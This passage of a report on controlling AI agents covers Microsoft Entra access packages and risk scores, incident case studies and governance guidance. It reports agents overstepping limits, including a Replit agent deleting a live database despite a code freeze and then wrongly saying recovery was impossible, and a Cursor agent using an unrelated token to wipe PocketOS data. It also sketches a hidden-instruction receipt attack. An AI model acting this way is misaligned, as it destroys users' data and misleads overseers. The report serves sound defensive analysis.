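5. Shortly before the 90 days are up, Entra notifies the head of accounts. She can request an extension, which may need fresh approval. If she does nothing, the agent loses its access.

The last step is sensible because a forgotten agent stops working instead of keeping its access for years. But a firm with 200 agents on 90-day packages would have about 800 renewals a year, and an approver could easily start approving them without reading them.

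If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra makes the sponsor's manager responsible for the agent. The manager then receives the notices about the agent, but may know nothing else about it.

An access package can only be as precise as the permissions it contains. If the expenses software has a single "edit claims" permission, the firm can't let the agent change a claim's status without also letting it change the amount. Microsoft also excludes some permissions from agents' packages, including roles in SAP's business software and roles on SharePoint sites. A firm that keeps its claims in SAP would have to grant the agent access some other way and track the end date itself.

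### Defaults, prices and 50 million agents

Access packages are optional. Without them, agents get their permissions through direct grants, which Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* describes as lacking expiry, approval and audit controls. Microsoft also offers a policy, still in preview, that warns an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. According to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, administrators have to turn the policy on.

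Creating agents is easier. In October, Microsoft told customers that from early November any employee would be able to create a blueprint, a template for agents, unless an administrator switched that ability off. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, welcomed the switch but thought it "absolutely not OK" to leave the ability on by default. A blueprint with no permissions has none to pass on to its agents, so the default is less permissive than it sounds. Still, a company whose administrators change nothing lets staff create blueprints freely and never cleans up unused agents.

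Several of the controls cost extra. Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026) gives the standalone price of Agent 365, and Microsoft (2026) gives the price of E7, the large Microsoft 365 plan that includes it. The other rows come from two Digital Matters guides for small organisations, *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) and *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026).

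| What the customer gets | What it costs or requires |
|---|---|
| Basic list of the company's agents | Included in Microsoft 365 Business plans |
| Usage figures for agents built on Microsoft's platforms | A qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription |
| Agent 365 | $15 per user per month |
| Microsoft 365 E7, including Agent 365 | $99 per user per month |
| Discovery of agents on employees' computers | Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, a security product |

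The users in the table are people. Customers assigned licences to agents during the early preview, but Microsoft now charges for each person who uses agents or is responsible for them. If 20 people at the engineering firm need Agent 365, the firm pays $300 a month whether they have 20 agents or 2,000, so the licence fee gives it no reason to delete old agents.

On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. That is about 250,000 a day, so people can't have examined most of them one by one. Agent 365 automatically copies in agents from other platforms that a company connects, and in September Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, to Entra identities. An identity makes it possible to limit an agent but doesn't itself impose limits. The 50 million figure is good evidence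 that companies now have lists of their agents. To show how far per-customer permissions have spread, Microsoft would need to publish how many of those agents have an expiry date, or how often Entra has refused their requests.

### Tightening access during a task

Administrators can already use Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules, to block every agent, all but approved agents, or agents that Entra rates as risky. Entra checks these rules when an agent requests a token, the credential that gives it access to a particular system. If an agent goes wrong just after receiving a token, Entra may not check it again until it needs a new one. Blocking is also a blunt response because it stops the agent from doing anything in that system.

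Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026), published on Microsoft's security blog on 19 October, announced controls that can change an agent's access while it works. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes the main ones. Dynamic Agent Risk gives each agent a continuously updated score, which rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or company intended. Dynamic Conditional Access restricts the agent's access as that score rises. Dynamic Permissions gives the agent only the access it needs for one task, for as long as the task lasts, and never more authority than the person it works for.

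Suppose the expenses agent has 60 claims to check, and the receipt attached to claim 23 contains hidden text telling it to change an employee's bank details. If the controls work as Microsoft intends, the task could go like this:

1. The agent starts with permission to read claims and change their status. It checks the first 22 normally.
2. After reading the receipt, it tries to open the payroll records, which it doesn't need for this task. Its risk score rises.
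3. Entra removes its permission to change anything. The agent can still read the other 37 claims and list the problems it finds, but it can't mark a claim as checked or edit payroll.
4. If the score keeps rising, the firm can require a person to approve any action with serious consequences, or isolate the agent, or stop it.

The accounts staff still get most of the work they wanted, and the firm doesn't have to either trust the agent completely or shut it down. The third step reduces the agent's scope, and the fourth lowers its autonomy level by requiring approval. *The Digital Apprentice* proposed a similar automatic demotion when an agent's work gets worse. The responses Microsoft lists all take access away, so an agent that checks claims perfectly for a year gets no extra autonomy from its low score. An administrator would have to decide on any promotion.

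These controls help only if the score rises before the agent does damage. If the agent already had permission to edit payroll, the first sign of trouble could be changed bank details, and removing its write access then would be too late. The starting permissions therefore matter more than the score. Read access can also do harm, since an agent that can read 60 claims and contact outside websites could send employees' addresses to an attacker. Digital Matters lists narrower data and network access among the possible responses, and a careful administrator would want both for this agent.

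Microsoft also plans to have AI do some of the supervision. When an agent's score changes, Guardian Agents would investigate and could either recommend containing the agent or contain it themselves, under rules that people set. They would resemble the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, but would respond to an agent's behaviour over time instead of judging each proposed action. A mistaken Guardian Agent could interrupt harmless work, such as an end-of-year audit that needs unusual records.

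In October the controls were in private preview, according to a GeekWire report that Digital Matters relays. On 17 November Microsoft moved the risk score to preview. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* describes how Bradley (2026), a security specialist, tried the permissions feature in a test account the same day. The feature looks for excessive permissions and can remove them, but it didn't support many types of resource, and for some apps it reported "Unable to check". Bradley expected "a complete lack of uptake" for the feature in that state. This was one person's first look at an early version, so it is weak evidence about uptake in a year's time. But it shows that in November companies couldn't yet rely on the feature across all their software.

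Bradley also found a setting that stops one agent from holding two incompatible roles, such as creating invoices and approving payments. Splitting the roles between two agents is safer, but Wei and Xiong's warning about agents that each stay within their own limits also applies here. A fake invoice with hidden instructions could fool the first agent into entering it and the second into paying it.

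### Agents built in Salesforce

A sales team might build its agents in Agentforce, the agent platform of the business software company Salesforce. As on Microsoft's platform, each customer's own staff set the limits, so rules can differ between customers. But staff have traditionally had to set Agentforce limits in a separate console. According to Microsoft's announcement, each platform may have its own console and its own record of agents, and IT and security staff have to work in each one.

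The two companies' software also enforces limits at different points. When an agent requests a token, Entra can control whether it gets into a system and with which broad permissions, such as reading or writing. These checks can vary by customer, but limits on amounts have to be enforced closer to the action. For example, a sales team might want its agent to offer discounts of up to 5% by itself and ask a manager about anything larger. A token request doesn't include the size of a discount, so the firm would probably have to set this rule in Salesforce, where the discount is recorded.

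HubSpot's Breeze also applies its controls close to the point where the agent acts. Staufer and colleagues found that whether Breeze asks for approval depends partly on how the agent starts. Microsoft's new controls instead depend on how the agent has been behaving.

Microsoft is extending its access controls to agents on other companies' platforms. Agents from connected platforms, including Salesforce, Amazon, Google and ServiceNow, automatically receive an Entra identity, and Microsoft expects to finish this rollout in December. Administrators can then revoke a Salesforce agent's access from Entra and apply whichever Conditional Access rules Microsoft supports for that platform. This should make it quicker to cut off an agent that misbehaves, but the sales team would still need its discount rule.

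### Agents that staff install or lend their access to

These controls work best for agents that a company knows about, but employees can also install agents themselves, such as Claude Code or Codex. Microsoft's discovery tools can recognise 60 types of agent on employees' computers, up from 25 before October. In October, discovery worked fully on Windows and was in preview on Macs. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), discovery depends on observed activity, so an agent installed but not yet run may not appear. Microsoft also plans to give identities to unfamiliar agents that its sensors find. An agent on an employee's personal laptop could still go undetected if the company has no sensors there.

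Agents that borrow an employee's permissions are harder to control because they can look like the employee. Suppose a firm has a Conditional Access rule that keeps agents out of its payment system, and the head of accounts asks an AI assistant working through her sign-in to "sort out the travel claims". EntraDiff reports that rules aimed at agents don't cover this case, because Entra evaluates the person the agent is acting for. She is allowed into the payment system, so the assistant may get in too, and if she has let it use her power to approve payments, it can approve them. The firm could remove that power, but then she couldn't do her job.

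The October design is meant to solve this by restricting the agent without changing the employee's own access. Its rule that an agent can never have more authority than its user wouldn't be enough here, because the head of accounts already has the authority that makes the assistant dangerous. The firm would also need to limit the assistant to the task, for instance by letting it read claims and nothing else.

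Some agents have their own user accounts, but rules written for "all users" don't apply to those accounts. If a firm bars all users from its payment system at weekends, an agent with its own account could still get in unless the firm writes a second rule for agents.

An administrator could block every agent identity in the company, but Microsoft warns that this can break existing agents and push teams towards older, less transparent kinds of software account. The expenses agent might then keep running under one of those accounts, with no sponsor to notify and no end date.

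## Agents that damaged production systems, and the controls added afterwards

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted two companies' live databases and, by one account, took down part of Amazon's cloud. In all three cases, the agent had more access than its job needed. Afterwards, the companies mostly narrowed that access or made deletions reversible, and only Amazon required extra human approval.

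### Replit's agent and a live database

Replit lets people with no programming skills build an app by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was nine days into building an app this way. According to SaaStr, the agent was working on the app's live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and live use. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

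The agent deleted the database anyway, including records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. The Stack noted that Replit's own documentation described how to do it. Lemkin seems to have lost time but no data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, while Fast Company, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit with the recovery.

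Replit and SaaStr largely agreed on the cause. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund. SaaStr took a little of the blame because nobody there had thought to ask whether the test and live versions shared a database. But Replit had designed them to share one, and it sold to people who couldn't be expected to check.

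Lemkin reported the deletion on 18 July. Two days later, Masad said Replit had started giving apps separate test and live databases. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the feature was in beta by 24 July, at first only for new apps. On 5 December, Replit (2025) made a new version of its database the default for all new apps. With that version, publishing an app automatically creates a separate live database, which the agent can't modify. For apps on older databases, Replit still leaves it to users to turn on a separate live database when publishing, though it is gradually moving those apps to the new version.

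Narrower scope would have prevented this loss, because the agent could only have destroyed test data. Lower autonomy, with a prompt for every database command, might also have prevented it. Lemkin was clearly trying to stop any changes, so he would probably have refused a request to delete everything if he had understood it. But he had spent more than 100 hours on the project, and approval fatigue could easily have led him to miss the dangerous command.

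The test and live databases aren't completely separate. When a user publishes an update, Replit applies changes in the test database's structure to the live one. A renamed column can lose its data if the user doesn't confirm the rename, though Replit warns about such changes and waits for approval. The agent can also still read most live databases through a read-only copy, so separating the databases does little to prevent leaks.

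Gartner expects many companies to reduce agents' autonomy after failures, but Replit offered more. On 19 September, 63 days after Lemkin's report, Replit (2025) let users choose among four autonomy levels, the highest of which it described as "completely autonomous planning". This is reasonable if the agent can only damage test data, but it doesn't address the agent's failure to obey the freeze. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

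### Kiro and Amazon's cost-tracking service

Much less is public about the second case. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their spending, went down for about 13 hours in a mainland China region, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. WIXX relayed a February 2026 Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). If so, Kiro could probably do whatever the engineers could.

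Amazon rejected this account the next day. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

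Amazon is probably right about the access controls, and its account is compatible with the newspaper's. Somebody gave a role too many permissions, and an agent using that role deleted a live environment. The agent's behavior still matters, because an engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment but might well have looked for a smaller repair first. If Kiro asks before every action by default, someone either changed that setting or approved the deletion, and Amazon's statement doesn't establish which.

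The evidence on both sides is thin. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report. Amazon and the newspaper also dispute whether there was a second incident. Amazon told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error, then wrote that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second event happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

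According to Amazon, narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption, because a correctly configured role wouldn't have allowed the change. Giving the agent less autonomy would probably have prevented it too, and Amazon has since added safeguards that do this, including mandatory peer review, in which a second person must approve production access. Amazon didn't say when it added the safeguards, but it described them as already in place in February, at most ten weeks after the interruption. They apply to Amazon's own staff, and Amazon didn't announce any change to Kiro for its customers.

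### PocketOS and a token in the wrong file

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

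The agent needed an API token to give Railway commands, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data. With one command, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

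The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. That figure may come from Crane's post, which he wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when the rental companies were already working again with large gaps in their data. Railway later recovered everything from separate disaster backups.

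Crane blamed both vendors. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and his project rules also prohibited such commands. He published the agent's written "confession" that it had guessed when it should have checked. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done.

Crane's strongest complaint was that all of Railway's tokens were effectively all-powerful. But Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, such as staging. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Crane's token had the widest access possible and that "the right scope existed", but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

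Railway's defence is only partly right. Crane needed to change domains on his live site, so even a project token would have needed access to the live environment, where it could probably have deleted the database too. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the loss, but Railway didn't offer one. A person reviewing the command before it ran would also have prevented the loss, since the command contained the word "volumeDelete".

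Railway added a control that holds deleted data for 48 hours so that the customer can undo the deletion. It doesn't limit the agent's scope or autonomy, so the agent can still issue the same command without asking anyone. In Tomašev and colleagues' terms, Railway made an irreversible action reversible. A Railway employee confirmed the change around 27 April, about three days after the deletion, in the company forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum). Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced it to all customers on 1 May and gave the agent incident as the reason.

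The delay would have saved PocketOS's data, because everyone there noticed the deletion immediately. It would help less if an agent deleted an archive that nobody opened for a month. The delay also applies only when a whole volume is deleted. An agent with the database password could empty every table without deleting the volume, and the customer would then need a backup to recover the data.

### Which controls became defaults

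| Control | Added after | Who has it | Time from incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live databases | Replit | All new Replit apps, by default | 6 days to a beta, 140 days to the general default |
| 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | PocketOS | All Railway customers, by default | About 3 days |
| Second person's review for production access | Kiro | Amazon's own staff | Undated, ten weeks at most |
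| Read-only tokens | Not added | Nobody on Railway in August 2026 | Still missing after more than three months |

The two controls that became defaults, using a test database and delaying permanent deletion by two days, hardly inconvenience developers. Requiring a second person's approval takes up someone's time on every change, which may be why that control did not spread beyond one company.

Read-only tokens would cost customers nothing either, but Railway would have to build them. A customer asked for them around August 2025, months before PocketOS lost its data (mariocodesforfun, in *API Token Read Only Access*). A year later, another customer, worried that an agent would delete live data, asked again and learned that they still didn't exist (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). The accepted answer suggested telling the agent to ask permission before doing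 anything destructive. Crane's agent already had written rules of that kind when it deleted his database.

Railway did add one form of narrower access, groups that limit which projects an employee can see, but its *Changelog #0303* (2026), dated 14 August, offers them only as a beta to Enterprise customers who commit to a minimum spend. A small company like PocketOS might well not qualify. Twelve days later another hosting platform, Qovery (2026), released tokens that customers can restrict to specific actions, citing AI agents as one reason. Crane had asked for something very similar, but he wasn't using Qovery.

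### How far incidents explain the changes

Railway and Replit had each done much of the work on their new controls before their incidents, so their quick responses (three days at Railway and six at Replit) are weaker evidence that incidents drive adoption than they first appear. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, and its engineers only had to extend the delay to commands sent through the API. Replit had probably announced separate databases about two months before its incident. Plushcap summarises a Replit post on safe "vibe coding" (building software by describing it to an AI) that promises this separation. Plushcap gives no date for the post, but the post closely matches a safety release that Replit (2025) published on 16 May.

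The incidents therefore seem to have sped up changes that were easy to make or already planned. This is less certain for the later dates. Replit cited reliability and performance when it made its new database the default in December, so the 140 days may not reflect a response to Lemkin.

Railway also responded differently to two similar deletions, only one of which was widely publicised. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer removed the wrong volume with the same API command and lost a live database (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. Railway did not change the command, and its forum software later marked the thread as solved. Crane's post about the same gap drew 6.5 million views, according to Notebookcheck, and Railway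 closed the gap within days.

The obvious difference between the two cases is publicity, but another is that Crane's involved an AI agent, whereas the earlier customer described the mistake as their own. One pair of cases is not enough to separate these two explanations. Railway took about three days if the count starts at Crane's widely known failure, and about fourteen if it starts at the earlier, obscure one.

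Counts based on news reports miss most obscure failures, so they overstate how often incidents lead to new controls. Suppose agents cause 100 serious deletions in a year. Ten become news, and vendors add a control after eight of them. The other 90 stay private, and vendors add a control after four. Someone relying on news reports would conclude that 80% of incidents lead to a new control, when the true figure is 12%.

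Some failures and the fixes that follow them are never made public, which pushes the error the other way. Without the leak to the Financial Times, Amazon's peer review might never have become public. Companies can also miss incidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' live systems without authorisation, and that one had gone unnoticed for months. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Measuring how often incidents lead to changes would require following up all of them, including the unremarkable ones.

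A fix at one vendor also doesn't protect customers of other vendors. In July 2026, three months after the PocketOS deletion, an agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database it had mistaken for a test database, and backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Replit had begun removing that kind of access from its own agent fifteen months earlier.

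## What organisations are advised to do with agents, and what they report doing

After agents caused damage, Replit separated test data from live data and Amazon required a second person's review. In 2026, the World Economic Forum, Singapore's government and security agencies in five countries advised organisations to set limits like these in advance. They broadly agree that an agent should start on low-risk work with little access, and get more autonomy only when evidence supports it. Very little of this advice is legally binding. In a survey of 1,100 decision-makers, most said they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

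### What the security agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

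Within those limits, the agencies recommend phased autonomy, in which an organisation widens an agent's access and independence in steps, evaluates it continuously, and uses the results to decide whether to go further or roll back. They also recommend testing agents at different autonomy levels. For the shoe shop's agent, two months of drafts that staff rarely corrected are good evidence that it drafts refunds well, but weak evidence of how it behaves when it can pay out money unchecked.

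The agencies advise having a person approve high-impact actions in advance, however good the agent's record is. Their examples include resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. They say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions count as high-impact.

The agencies recommend that a second agent check new tasks against policy, and they accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions. For high-stakes actions, they also want a person to approve. OpenAI's Auto-review can approve Codex's requests for network access without a person, although many of those requests would need human approval under a literal reading of the guidance.

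The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker later takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses the agent's access to approve payments without setting off an alarm.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". On 11 August, it applied the guidance to a real incident, in which an agent completed its user's task partly by removing another customer from a waiting list (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. The directorate advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks. But most people would probably have thought a task involving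 a waiting list was low-risk, so this advice is harder to apply than it sounds.

### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, is more specific about who must approve what. It advises organisations to keep one document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, for each use of an agent. The profile records the agent's purpose, the systems it can reach, what it may and may not do, how software enforces those limits, the test results and who signed off. An agent used in two workflows can have two profiles with different permissions.

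The organisation fills in the profile over three phases:

1. Design and assessment. The team decides what the agent may do, assigns a risk tier and sets the test results it must achieve. The person responsible for the deployment and the person responsible for its risks both approve the plan.
2. Preparation and deployment. Engineers build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox. It has to meet the thresholds repeatedly, including on high-impact cases. Staff must also have tested pausing it, revoking its access and reversing its work.
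3. Monitoring and improvement. The organisation gives the agent more autonomy only if new test results support it, live operation has been stable, and the responsible people sign again.

Suppose the shoe shop wants to let its agent issue refunds of up to $100 without approval, instead of $50. Under the playbook, even if the agent had a good record on $40 refunds, the shop would test it on refunds between $50 and $100, including some fraudulent claims, and compare the results with a threshold set beforehand. It would then check the agent's live record for problems and get two signatures.

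The playbook ties test results to one version of the system. If the shop changes the underlying model, it has to consider whether the old results still count. This rule would be demanding for companies that use commercial agents, because they would have to notice each change a vendor made, such as Anthropic's changes to what auto mode allows, and decide whether the agent needs to be approved again.

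The Forum also says that no critical limit should depend solely on AI-based oversight. Auto mode wouldn't meet this standard by itself, because its reviewer is a model. A company could add a sandbox, a written deny rule or a login with fewer permissions.

To limit approval fatigue, the Forum recommends rotating approvers and regularly testing them on cases with known answers. In Anthropic's experiment, which was a test of this kind, testers missed most of the dangerous commands. A company that ran such a test on its own staff would learn whether its approval prompts were worth keeping.

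The playbook draws on workshops and interviews, and the Forum calls its model an early contribution. The playbook includes no results from companies that have used the profile, so there is no evidence yet on whether the extra paperwork prevents damage.

### How much evidence is enough

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the digital ministry, MDDI. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*, the framework recommends testing before deployment whether an agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools accurately. It also recommends that approval requests be easy to digest and include the context. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May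 added case studies and advice on third-party agents and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily.

| Source of advice | Before the agent goes live | Before it gets more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | Threat modelling, sandbox tests, simulated attacks | Continuous evaluation, with a rollback after failures |
| World Economic Forum | Test thresholds for the risk tier, a tested way to stop the agent, sign-offs | New test results, stable live operation, new sign-offs |
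| Singapore | Tests of task completion, policy compliance and tool use | Gradual rollout with continuous monitoring |

The security agencies give no pass mark for autonomy, and the Forum leaves each organisation to set its own. A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose an agent has made n decisions without a serious error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate of roughly:

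p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean refunds, the shop can be fairly confident that the agent makes a serious error less than 1% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. That is a reasonable amount of evidence for a $40 payment, but no company could test database deletion this way on a live system. It would be better off removing the agent's ability to delete the database or making deletion reversible.

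The formula is also valid only if future requests resemble past ones. An attacker can violate that condition by planting instructions in a customer's email, and having processed thousands of ordinary refunds is no evidence that the agent would resist those instructions.

### Which duties are binding, and from when

The documents above are guidance. The most relevant binding rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can override or stop them. For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so an agent could comply and still have a good deal of autonomy.

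Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in a list of sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices.

The amendment also keeps an exemption for older systems. If an agent is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Vendors replace the models in their agents every few months, so the exemption may not last long if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

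Most ordinary business agents are outside these rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the sensitive areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. An agent that issues shoe refunds or fixes software tests doesn't normally fall into any of these areas, but one that screens job applications falls under employment.

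Whether an agent falls under the rules depends on its purpose, and its autonomy level makes little difference. Arthur Cox, another law firm, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants for a manager to consider is therefore in the same category as one that rejects them by itself. Systems that don't materially affect decisions are exempt, but Gowling WLG describes this exception as narrow. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either, because regulators would assess the whole system together.

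General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, a system marketed as suitable for almost anything can count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines won't be binding even in final form, but a company that advertises a general office agent for sorting CVs would be unwise to assume that Article 14 doesn't apply.

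A customer may also take on the provider's obligations if it uses an agent to rank job applicants when the vendor has clearly excluded hiring. The customer would then have to show that people can oversee a system it didn't build.

### What 1,100 decision-makers reported

On 22 October, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Illumio, the company behind the survey, sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another.

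| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They let AI take decisions and actions that needed human approval a year earlier | 70% |
| They have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems | 84% |
| They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| They deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| Defining what an agent may do is one of their two main controls | About 25% |

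Of the respondents, 70% have given AI more autonomy and 51% can't audit everything their agents do. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% of them are in both groups, because the two shares add up to 121%. The overlap could be as high as 51%.

The 70% figure is good evidence that the change is widespread, but it doesn't measure its size. A company that stopped approving an agent's calendar invitations could truthfully give the same answer as one that let an agent change its live systems. More worryingly, roughly three in ten organisations said in a separate answer that they would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

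The answers also don't show whether a company removed a check or replaced it with another. A company whose programmers switched from approval prompts to Claude Code's auto mode could be among the 70%, even if its agents had become safer.

The gap between 84% and 49% is partly due to wording. "Visibility" can mean a dashboard that lists connected systems, whereas an organisation with even one unlogged tool can't audit "every action". The auditing question is still the better guide to whether an organisation could find out which agent deleted its customer records and when.

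Illumio's interest matters most for the finding about defined permissions. Respondents could name only two main controls, so the 25% isn't the share of organisations that limit what agents may do. A company might have a careful list of permissions but rank it third. Containing the agent from outside, one of the more popular answers, also restricts what an agent can reach. The result suggests that few security teams treat written permissions as their main defence, but it is weak evidence that three-quarters of organisations do without them.

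About a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen one access data it shouldn't have or start an unapproved action. Three-quarters reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. A warning sign needn't involve damage, so these figures don't show how often serious incidents happen.

IT and security staff may not know what other departments are running, so the real figures may be worse than the reported ones. Sampling error matters less, because with a random sample of 1,100 it would move a result by about three percentage points in either direction.

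### Other evidence on governance

In April, Gartner (2026) announced that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for AI agents. It gave no sample size or question wording, and it sells governance advice to the organisations it describes. The figure measures organisations' confidence in their governance, so it could fall as they learn more about the risks, even while their controls improve.

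The 13% figure is consistent with the 84% who claimed visibility, because a company can know which systems its agents use and still think it has the wrong rules for them. The two surveys don't establish a trend, since they asked different questions and may have reached very different organisations.

*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report by Amazon Web Services on European businesses. In a survey that Amazon commissioned, more than half of the businesses used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly. The survey covered AI of every kind, including tools such as translation software, so these figures are not specific to agents.

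For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues reviewed what developers had published about 30 products, rather than relying on companies to assess themselves. At the end of 2025, a third of the products had no documented way to pause or stop the agent, and most had no documented sandbox. A customer following the World Economic Forum's playbook would often have had to question the vendor or run its own tests to complete the profile.

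The Index predates most of the product changes of 2026, including auto mode and Auto-review, so vendors may have since added or documented some of the missing controls. It also covers only what vendors offer, so it doesn't show which controls customers turn on.

### How autonomy gets ahead of the controls

Raising an agent's autonomy is usually much easier than limiting its scope. In Claude Code, turning on bypass mode or clicking "don't ask again" takes a few seconds. Limiting what the agent can access takes longer, because somebody has to find out which systems it needs, create a login with access to only those systems and fix whatever stops working. Vendors can also raise autonomy for everyone by changing a default, but they can't know which of a customer's databases an agent should never access.

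Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that companies don't want to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio profits if companies believe this, but the explanation is plausible, because an agent with broad access is useful from its first day and the risk may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. PocketOS's founder had no reason to replace his unrestricted token while it was working.

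Slow reviews make the problem worse. Amazon interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for its report, and found that some organisations still used approval processes designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. Interviews like these are more useful for learning why people avoid controls than for measuring how many do.

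A company can fall behind on reviewing agents even if its security team works hard. If staff launch ten agents a month and the team can review only four, after a year it will have reviewed 48, and 72 will be running without a review. If the company had made every agent wait for review, the last one in the queue would wait 18 months, and its owner would be strongly tempted to run it anyway.

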